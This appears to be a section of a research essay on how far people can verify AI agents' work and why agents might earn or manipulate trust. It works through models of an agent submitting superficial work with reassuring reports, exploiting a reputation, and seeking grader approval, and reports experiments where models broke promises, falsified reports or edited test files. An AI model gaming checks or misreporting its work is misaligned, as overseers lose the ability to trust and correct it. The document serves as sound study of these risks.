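Suppose a coding agent can query a database and send email. Each tool may work perfectly while the agent emails the wrong customers because it used the wrong query. Wang and Huang build their Proposition 2 on such interactions. With T tools, they assume that the work has at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

aspects of quality, where α is the share of pairs of tools that affect each other. The tenth tool adds up to nine new pairs, and the hundredth adds up to 99.

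Under this assumption, if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of aspects evaluated falls towards zero. If α = 0.2 and a developer can afford two checks per tool, then 10 tools have 19 aspects, and the 20 checks cover them all. With 100 tools there are 1,090 aspects and 200 checks, so coverage is 18%. With 1,000 tools, coverage is 2%.

The calculation holds only if every interaction needs its own check and each check takes some minimum effort. Many interactions don't need a separate check. Restarting the server tests the agent's edit, the database commands and the order in which they run together. A filter that blocks outgoing messages containing customer data covers every pair of tools that could leak it. A developer who inspects a random 5% of finished tasks can expect to see about 5% of the interactions that occurred, however many tools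 the agent has.

Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one evaluation could cover the whole task. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves other aspects of quality uncontrolled. Their reply is good when strengths can offset weaknesses in the score, since polish can then make up for a hidden fault, but poor when any fault causes failure, because the agent can then pass only by getting everything right.

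The assumption is safer for faults that don't affect a visible result, such as a security hole or a private file copied to the wrong place. Someone may have to think of each dangerous combination separately. Combinations of three or more tools, which the formula doesn't count, make this harder still.

Wang and Huang also conclude that distortion grows as coverage falls, but this doesn't follow from their model. In the earlier coding example, the evaluation measured one of two equally valuable aspects, and the developer lost about 4% of the attainable quality. If it measured one aspect in 100, with the other assumptions unchanged, the loss would be only 0.3%, because the agent gives half its weight to what the developer wants and a single measured aspect can draw away only a little of its effort. If the agent instead gave 99% of its weight to the evaluation, the same drop in coverage would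 raise the loss from 28% to 78%. Adding tools therefore does the most harm when an agent cares about little except its score.

One suggested experiment is to give the same model more tools and measure the quality of the work that nobody evaluates. It could also test whether each interaction needs its own check, if it included some faults that a single test of the finished work would reveal.

### What people can afford to verify

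People could check much more AI work if they had unlimited time, so the size of the gap partly depends on what checking is worth to them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in an economy. Automation makes sense when it costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do the task. Verification makes sense when it costs less than a budget that reflects the task's value. They define the measurability gap as

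Δm = m_A − m_H

where m_A is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and m_H is the share that people can afford to verify.

A firm can safely automate work that is cheap to automate and to check. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check falls into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm may still profit by deploying agents there, because it keeps the gains while other people bear part of the harm. Work that is expensive to automate stays with people, whether or not anyone can check the results.

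Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation while verification depends on scarce human expertise. An expert checks faster than a novice but charges more. Experts also learn by doing routine work, so automating that work may leave fewer experts later. The theory fits the fact that early adoption began with chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds. But Catalini and colleagues don't measure the share of work that systems do or the share that humans can check, so the widening is a prediction.

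The formula for the measurability gap can also miss part of the problem. Suppose agents can cheaply do 60 tasks out of 100, and people can afford to check 60, but only 40 tasks are in both groups. The gap is then zero, yet agents can cheaply do 20 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Those 20 tasks matter more to the argument about trust than the size of the gap, because v is low on them and a system could still gain approval.

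### Proofs that need no trust

For some work, a machine can do nearly all the checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, which no human could digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step.

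The communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they established:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined, is correct.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
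- Several separately written proof checkers accept the proof.

None of these checks requires anyone to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. In terms of the earlier model, k is close to zero, because a proof checker would reject an invalid step regardless of the system's confidence, fluency or reputation. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that one independent checker accepted it in about 28 minutes.

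A proof checker also returns only yes or no, which is a single dimension of feedback by Wang and Huang's count, but that result depends on every step of the proof. Wang and Huang accept that formal verification can fall outside their theory.

People still have to trust the checking software and the statement of the theorem, but not the system that wrote the proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who works on Lean, describes a series of bugs that people found in proof checkers that year with the help of AI. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but built con-leche, a checker that has been proven unable to accept a false theorem. The proof assumes standard set theory. The Lean and Mathlib communities used con-leche on the Riemann proof, and ran the checkers on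 an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Experts had examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude proved it, but a developer who asks an agent for a new program seldom has a formal statement that experts have already examined. If the agent writes both the statement and the proof, it could prove something true but useless.

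The checking gap reappears when someone wants to understand the proof, because a reader can be certain that the theorem is true and still be unable to tell whether an explanation of the proof is right. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the mathematician James Maynard's remark that no human fully understands the proof yet. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge relied on a machine-written summary to explain Claude's parts of the argument and warned that the explanation might make no sense.

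The same method works for some software. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud division verifies Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. The proofs cover only the model, so the engineers test whether the real software matches it by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results.

### Work that widens the gap

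The size of the gap depends heavily on the domain. It is small when someone can define success precisely and test for it with a machine or a quick trial. Mathematics with an agreed formal statement is the clearest case, and fixing an error comes close when it's easy to see whether the error has stopped. A system gains little by making bad work of this kind look good, as long as the overseer runs the test.

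The gap widens when people don't agree on what good work is. In policy advice, design or research planning, there may be no test to run. Even experienced researchers have often disagreed about which safety proposals were better. The gap also widens when a fault is rare or stays hidden for a long time. One successful login shows that a login page works, but a thousand successful logins wouldn't show that it keeps every attacker out.

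Volume can also make work hard to check, even when the work is easy to check in principle. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study could have found the right answer in the passage, but not in the three minutes they had. An overseer who is short of time relies more on summaries, which the system often writes itself.

A single job often includes some work that the overseer can easily check and some that they can't. When the coding agent repairs the database error, the developer can test the repair by restarting the server, but can't as easily test the agent's claim that the change won't cause problems elsewhere. The agent has to earn the developer's trust in the repair by making it work, but it could influence that trust by how it describes the risk of other problems.

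Greater capability can widen the gap, because people give more capable systems work that is harder to judge. It can also narrow the gap, because such systems can produce evidence that would once have taken too much human labour, as Claude did with 17 million lines of proof. A capable agent might supply a proof along with its code if the developer can state the required property precisely. It has nothing comparable to offer when the developer can only ask for a program that is pleasant to use and easy to maintain.

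## Longer horizons and wider delegation

A developer who trusts a coding agent gives it the next task with less checking, then a larger task, and eventually perhaps access to the live database. Trust gained on one task therefore continues to benefit the agent on later ones. The benefit is greater when overseers hand over more power and when they expect to rely on the agent for longer. An agent that responds to these later benefits has a reason to protect its reputation, which it can do by working honestly or by hiding its faults.

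### What overseers hand over

OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, show how much an ordinary user can now delegate. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, can run day and night, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities, such as watching for apartments that suit the user's budget. These assistants have a continuing role to lose, unlike a chatbot that answers a single question.

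Users can also let Dots spend money. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. But Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the company expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set in advance. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy computing power and other services by themselves, also within limits. Such an agent could gain resources directly from a user's trust.

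The best data on how people delegate come from coding. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions and compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.) So experienced users kept monitoring the agent even when they didn't approve each step, much like the trusting players in Perret and colleagues' game, who check occasionally instead of every round.

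The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, but it should have jumped with each new model if users were simply giving more capable models more freedom. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. It also concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

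At Anthropic, Claude's capability and freedom grew together. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the idea that overseers give more freedom to more capable systems, though staff were also learning to use the tool. Staff use Claude for AI research, where it has considerable power. In one case, an automated check blocked Claude's attempt to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, which would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics chips.

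### Approval without reading

People may keep their formal power to approve an agent's actions but stop using it carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions. Most of these actions are safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more critically.

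In an experiment that gives stronger evidence, an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose in this artificial environment than in their own projects, so people may refuse more often in real work. Anthropic was also making the case for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, the company began making that check the default for most individual subscribers and teams, so they no longer approve each action.

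Other research also finds that approval is a weak safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. Participants who had written their own permission rules saw only the actions that their rules referred to them, and approved 67% of those that went beyond the task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking.

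A user can approve an agent's action, or merge its code, without trusting it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue. If a permission system used those approvals to decide what to allow next, an agent could gain permissions because its user was tired, without having earned or shaped the user's trust.

### One shortcut in a long relationship

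A simple calculation shows how the value of future trust affects the choice between earning trust and shaping it. Suppose the coding agent can save g = 3 units of effort now by submitting a superficial repair with a reassuring report. The developer's trust is worth b = 1 unit to the agent in every later period. With probability p, the developer discovers the shortcut and never trusts the agent again.

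The agent counts a payoff one period ahead as worth d times the same payoff now. This discount factor, d, can also stand for the probability that the relationship lasts another period. The expected loss from the shortcut is then

p·b·(d + d² + d³ + …) = p·b·d/(1 − d)

and shaping pays when g is greater than this.

| Discount factor (d) | Expected length of the relationship | Expected loss when p = 10% | Shaping pays if p is below |
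|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 periods | 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 20 periods | 1.9 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 100 periods | 9.9 | 3% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 periods | 99.9 | 0.3% |

With a 10% chance of discovery, the agent gains by shaping at d = 0.9, since it saves 3 units and expects to lose 0.9. At d = 0.99 it expects to lose 9.9, so it does better by being honest. The same condition applies to an agent that takes the shortcut in every period, because it saves the same amount and runs the same risk each time.

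A longer horizon therefore favours honesty unless detection also weakens. At d = 0.99, shaping becomes the better choice again once p falls below about 3%. Detection may weaken because the work is hard to check or because users stop reading. The testers' refusal rates can serve as an illustration, although they measure how well people spot dangerous commands, not misleading reports. If p fell from 17% to 5%, an agent at d = 0.95 would switch from honesty to shaping, because its expected loss would drop from 3.2 units to just under 1. An agent at d = 0.99 would stay honest, because it would still expect to lose about 5 units.

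Discovery also deters less when it comes late. If a hidden security hole were discovered only 120 periods after the agent left it in place, the expected loss at d = 0.99 would drop from 9.9 to just under 3, which is no longer enough to deter the agent.

Wider delegation also changes b and g. If the developer's trust brings more valuable powers, b rises. At d = 0.9 and p = 10%, raising b from 1 to 4 increases the expected loss to 3.6, so honesty is the better choice for the agent even over the short horizon. But larger tasks also offer more to gain from shortcuts. If g rises fourfold as well, from 3 to 12, shaping is again the better choice. The better choice therefore depends on the ratio of g to b. An agent has the most reason to be honest when the present task is small compared with what it can expect later.

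The calculation so far assumes that an honest agent always keeps the developer's trust. In practice, a developer may also give up on an agent after an honest mistake. If this happens with probability q in each period, shaping pays when

g > b·d(p − q)/(1 − d + dq)

At d = 0.99 and p = 10%, the right-hand side is 4.5 when q is 1%, so honesty is still the better choice. When q is 2%, it falls to 2.7 and shaping becomes the better choice, because an honest agent that expects to lose the developer's trust soon anyway has less to lose. The deterrent depends on the developer being able to tell a dishonest report from an honest failure.

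A developer who forgives too quickly also weakens the deterrent. If the agent could win back full trust after 35 periods, the expected loss at d = 0.99 and p = 10% would be about 2.9, slightly less than the saving. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) examines a policy for a sender who can rebuild trust in this way. When trust falls below a lower threshold, the sender reports poor quality truthfully until trust reaches an upper threshold. The sender then presents poor quality as good until trust falls below the lower threshold again. An overseer who sampled only the periods of rebuilding would see only honest reports.

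### Building a record and cashing it in

The classic economic account of this behaviour is Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), in which a listener has to decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser might be a friend, who wants the same things as the listener, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each round the adviser knows something the listener needs to know, and the listener finds out afterwards whether the advice was true.

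An enemy that lies in the first round gains little and loses all influence. It can do better by giving accurate advice until enough depends on the answer, and then lying. The listener benefits in the meantime. Sobel uses the theory to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts and to describe when an adviser gains by exploiting its reputation.

The coding agent faces the same kind of choice. At d = 0.99 and p = 10%, it is honest as long as a shortcut saves less than 9.9 units. Suppose the developer, impressed by a hundred honest repairs, asks it to audit the company's whole payment system, where a superficial audit would save 20 units. The agent now gains by taking the shortcut. Its record is good evidence about small repairs, but the developer has relied on it to assign a task where the agent's incentives are different.

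The enemy in Sobel's model has fixed aims, plans ahead and understands how the listener will react. A system that flatters users only because training reinforced flattery has no plan to exploit their trust. The listener in the model also learns the truth after every round, whereas a developer may never find out that an audit was superficial. If lies stay hidden, an enemy does not need to wait for high stakes before lying.

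Unlike the enemy, some AI agents could also escape their reputations. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents that sell services in online markets, where a better and longer record attracts more business. At any point an agent can take some of the value that customers have entrusted to it, lose its reputation and start again from a weaker position, perhaps under a new identity. As its reputation improves, the agent has more to lose by doing this, but it can also take more. When new identities are easy to create and reputations recover quickly, the fear of losing a reputation may not keep the agent honest.

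A market could require agents to pay a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Gatta and colleagues find that this can reduce the temptation to cheat but also makes honest business more expensive, so agents may put less effort into quality. Their main application is blockchain markets, where anyone can register a new agent. A model from a large company can't abandon its identity so easily. But users may trust a product's name while the company changes the model behind it, so a later model may bear the consequences when an earlier one loses their trust.

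### An experiment with reported confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a choice much like the developer's. For each task, an agent reports whether it is confident of success, and a user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. The agent collects a fee for every delegated task, even if it fails. The user is unsure how honest and how able the agent is, and she sees its results only on the tasks she delegates.

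They prove that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure. The agent could then exaggerate without harming its reputation for honesty, so it would have no reason to report honestly. When the agent puts enough weight on the present fee, exaggerating becomes its only best response.

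An agent may understate its confidence in one situation, when it expects to fail and can keep the user from seeing the failure by discouraging her from delegating. This happens in equilibrium only when the user thinks most agents are dishonest.

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it the true probability of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It exaggerated more as the present fee counted for more, whether its reputation was fragile or secure, although the theory predicts this only when the reputation is fragile. In cases where the theory predicted that it would always exaggerate, it did so less often, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how safe its reputation was.

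The model's reports caused losses equal to 68% of what users could have gained from delegating. When Arghal and colleagues raised the share of able agents from zero to 100%, the loss fell from 562% of the possible gains to 36%. An able agent is no more honest, but its exaggeration does less harm because its confidence is more often justified. The experiment supplied the incentive, so it shows that a model can respond to one, but not that ordinary training produces a model that cares about fees or reputation.

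### What horizon a trained system has

A discount factor of 0.99 means little for a real system unless the system has a future to lose and something in it responds to that future. Whether an agent has such a future depends largely on how people run it. Su (2026) argues in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that the discount factor belongs to the software around a model, which keeps its memory, accounts and record of service, rather than to the model's trained parameters. If the owner erases the memory, accounts and record after every task, the discount factor is zero, and the agent can't gain anything later by being honest now.

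Su proves that an agent will keep working hard for an employer who can end the relationship if d is above a threshold. In the notation used here, the threshold is g/(g + b), which is 0.75 when g is 3 and b is 1. The proof assumes that a lazy agent is certain to lose the relationship, but the contract it describes ends only after the employer verifies a failure. If a lazy agent had a 10% chance of being discovered, the threshold would rise to about 0.97.

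A model also won't necessarily respond to a future payoff. In 240 runs with two language models, Su found that prompts that stressed incentives had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. But the tasks were short, and telling a model about a reward is different from training it on one.

Training could produce systems that respond to payoffs over very different periods. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines a fitness-seeker as an AI that pursues the things that lead training and developers to select it. The essay describes several kinds, which differ in whether future trust matters to them. The last row of the table adds schemers for comparison.

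| What the system pursues | How far ahead it looks | Whether it has a reason to care about trust tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Return on its current action | To the last reward that training credits to that action | Only if tomorrow's rewards count towards the action |
| Reward on the episode | To the end of the episode | Only if the episode lasts until tomorrow and trust affects its score |
| Influence through deployment | Through the decision to deploy it, and perhaps through its deployment | Yes, because overseers decide whether to keep using it |
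| A further long-term goal (a schemer) | Possibly decades | Yes, as a means to the goal |

In reinforcement learning, the return on an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward after the action, r₂ the next, and γ the training method's discount rate. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. Every action in the episode then has the same return, so a system that pursues return on the action behaves the same as one that pursues reward on the episode. The two systems behave differently when developers score actions separately, for example by having an overseer consider each action's later consequences and adding the overseer's approval to that action's return.

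An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, and it may be shorter or longer than a conversation. Suppose a developer trains an agent to review its own repairs and scores the review separately. The review is then its own episode, so an agent that seeks reward within an episode gains nothing during the review by protecting the reputation of its earlier work. But if the developer scored a month of work once, at the end, the same agent would have a reason to keep the developer's trust all month.

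To see how much episode length matters, suppose an episode consists of 100 repairs like the earlier one, and the agent cares about nothing that happens afterwards. Each repair brings the agent 1 unit while the developer trusts it. A shortcut saves 3 units but has a 10% chance of making the developer stop trusting it for the rest of the episode. If the agent doesn't discount future rewards, it does best by working honestly on the first 86 repairs and taking shortcuts on the last 14. If the episode had only 14 repairs, it would take shortcuts on all of them.

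The length of the tasks a system can complete doesn't by itself show how far ahead its aims reach. An agent may plan skilfully through ten hours of work and aim for nothing beyond the score at the end. A system that aims to stay in use might pursue that aim even in a one-minute conversation, by giving whichever answer makes people more likely to release it. Progress on longer tasks does let overseers delegate more, which makes their trust more valuable.

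It's also unclear what an agent that seeks reward on the episode does when nobody is scoring it. Redwood Research suggests that it may act as if it were still in training, since an agent that relaxed whenever it thought training had ended would sometimes be wrong and score worse. Developers might also keep training it during deployment. In either case, its behaviour would depend on how long it thinks the current episode is. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, it could value trust for months even if reward were its only aim.

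A system that pursues influence through deployment has the clearest reason to manage trust, because it will give up reward now to stay in use. Redwood Research distinguishes such a system from one that seeks reward on the episode with an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a system control over its own reward inside an isolated environment. The reward-seeking system should accept if it believes the offer, even if the developers then decide not to release the system, while one that seeks deployment should refuse.

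Developers are therefore more likely to notice the reward-seeker. If they keep discarding or retraining the systems that fail such tests, they may end up with systems that care about staying in use and so have longer horizons. Such a system might also look further ahead after its release. Once its continued use is secure and it can't gain much more influence soon, a slight concern for the more distant future could affect its behavior more.

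These are idealised types, and Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixed motives. Nobody has measured how common each type is. But a longer horizon could improve a system's record without making the system more trustworthy. At d = 0.99, the agent in the repeated calculation avoids shortcuts when the chance of discovery is 10% and takes them when it is 2%. A developer who judged it only by the tasks where discovery is more likely could not tell it from an honest agent.

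## Whether training makes systems respond to the incentive

A difference in payoff affects a coding agent's reports only if training has given the agent a habit of misleading people or a tendency to look for whatever its overseer rewards.

### The objection that reward is not the target

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought and rarely becomes what the agent wants. When an agent gets a reward for putting litter in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. If the agent wasn't thinking about reward at the time, training had no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Turner asks why the agent would link its work to reward any more than an agent in a blue room would link its work to blue walls.

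Training selects for anything that goes along with reward as strongly as it selects for seeking reward, so the fact that it selects agents that get a lot of reward doesn't show that those agents seek it. Suppose an agent is rewarded only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Turner adds that evolution selected for spreading genes without producing animals whose main aim is to spread their genes.

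Turner's argument is about a fairly extreme kind of agent, one that would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one. The argument about trust requires much less, only that a system responds to the incentive. An agent that mostly cares about repairing the database but words its report to suit the reviewer already does. So does a system with only a habit, like the one that held its claw between the camera and the ball.

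Even an agent that doesn't value reward may have a strategic reason to influence the people who give it. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of its reward button, if only to stop people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

Turner limits the main argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model directly towards the actions that scored well. *when is reward ever the optimization target* records a disagreement with the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also makes two concessions. First, when an agent trains on many kinds of task, all of them may reinforce thinking about reward, but each reinforces its own specialised habits only in its own setting. Second, starting from a language model changes which computations training can strengthen, in ways Turner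 had not yet analysed. These concessions matter more now than in 2022 because today's coding agents are language models that train on many kinds of task. They have also learned about tests, graders and reinforcement learning from text before they receive their first reward.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

When a model's grader and users want the same thing, its behaviour can't show which of them it is trying to please, and its written reasoning may not mention either. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured whether the models' behaviour changed too.

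In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, an automated grader gives higher scores to programs that build lists in a single expression, called a list comprehension, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions. The documents describe these preferences but never show an AI system acting on them, so neither copy could imitate what it had read. Both copies then wrote programs for tasks that didn't mention either preference.

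If f is a feature such as using comprehensions, then

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and users prefer the opposite − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite and users prefer f

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

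The disagreement between the parties is essential. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues taught models only one party's preference, and the models often assumed that the others shared it, so a model that started using comprehensions might have been trying to please its users.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three neutral questions of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Because models use some features much more often than others, they calculated gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a program shows a feature.

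Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader. In the pairings without the grader, it stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader's wishes in particular, rather than to everyone's. The rise was clear on two of the four sets examined most closely and mixed on the other two.

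A preference for comprehensions is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needed that tool to complete its coding task.

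| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested both checkpoints only in that condition would have concluded that the extra training made the model more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

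On separate tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. By that measure, the models would have seemed to change less.

### Checking the measurement

To test whether the method detects whom a model is trying to please, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead, which they attribute to weak training of that version and to the original model's leaning towards graders.

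Redwood Research provided two further models, which it had trained by rewarding code that passed its tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. The model based on gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap on comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5, another open model, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood's staff already had the impression that the gpt-oss-120b model had absorbed its training more thoroughly. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow trick for passing tests can't easily explain why these models also changed their coding style to suit the grader.

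The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or had more chances to recall them while reasoning, and found none that accounted for the change.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Either Olmo's training didn't make it attend to its grader, or the invented documents didn't change its beliefs enough to affect its work. The original method needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could have either explanation. At the least, the result is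 evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training models normally get before release. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argues that models keep at least some of their reasoning about reward, but is unsure how much has disappeared and how much is only hidden.

These results don't refute Turner, who expected capable agents to have secondary, weaker values about reward. A grader gap shows that a model favours the grader over one other party, but the model may favour something else over both. It is hard to maintain, though, that models have no representation of the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had such an internal representation during training, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its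 reward.

### How a trait spreads during training

Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, where a trait might be a confident tone or a habit of reasoning about the grader. The main term is the covariance between the trait and reward. For a trait that each attempt at a task either shows or doesn't, this is

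x(1 − x)(R₁ − R₀)

where x is the share of attempts that show the trait, R₁ is their average reward and R₀ is the average reward of the rest. In the simplest case, the trait becomes more common at a rate proportional to this number. If attempts with a confident summary earn 0.6 on average and the others earn 0.5, the number is 0.009 when 10% of attempts have such a summary and 0.025 when half do. It is zero when none do, since training can't strengthen something that never happens.

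The formula depends on the correlation, not its cause. In an artificial example from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a trait that tended to accompany good quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer.

A coding agent could learn to write misleading reports even from a grader that never reads them. If the agent at first writes confident summaries mainly when its repair has worked, confidence correlates with reward, and training makes confident summaries more common overall, including after repairs that failed. Training stops favoring confidence once it is equally common after success and failure. By then the developer can't use a summary's confidence to judge whether a repair worked, and a grader that ignores reports won't correct the problem.

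Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the traits a model has before reinforcement learning affect which ones the training amplifies. Two developers who use the same grader and tasks could therefore end up with different agents because one started with a more honest model.

### Why varied training might favour attention to the grader

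*Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reasoning about reward competes with local habits that score well on one kind of task. A coding agent with a local habit might return the exact value that a familiar type of test expects, while one that reasons about reward would work out what the grader is likely to check and provide it. In the model, either approach could eventually earn a perfect score, so which one prevails depends on what happens before then.

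Whether training favors reasoning about reward over relying on habit depends on three quantities. The skill gap is the difference in score between attempts where the system reasons about reward and attempts where it relies on habit. Learnability is how quickly each approach improves with practice. Transfer is how much practice on one kind of task, or environment, helps on the others. When there is only one environment, training can favor reasoning about reward if that approach starts with higher scores and habit improves too slowly to catch up, or if the two start level and reasoning about reward improves much faster.

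Variety in training tasks matters because asking what the grader will check is useful on almost every task, while a habit suited to one type of test may be useless on the next. In a simplified case, 1 attempt in 10,000 starts out reasoning about reward. On one kind of task, the early advantage of this reasoning multiplies its odds by 20 before habits specific to that task become as effective. The reasoning then appears in only 0.2% of attempts, and the task-specific habits remain dominant.

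If the agent is instead trained on ten kinds of task at once, and each kind passes on a quarter of its effect to each of the others, the push towards reasoning about reward becomes 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 times as strong. The push from one kind of task multiplies the odds by 20, so the combined push multiplies them by 20 to the power 3.25, or about 17,000, and 63% of attempts end up reasoning about reward. But if the local habits transferred equally well, they would catch up 3.25 times as quickly, and the advantage of training on varied tasks would disappear.

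In the more elaborate simulations in *Physics of RL*, environments differ and both approaches can improve. Reasoning about reward became more common as the environments became more varied, if it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills did. With enough variety, it could become dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

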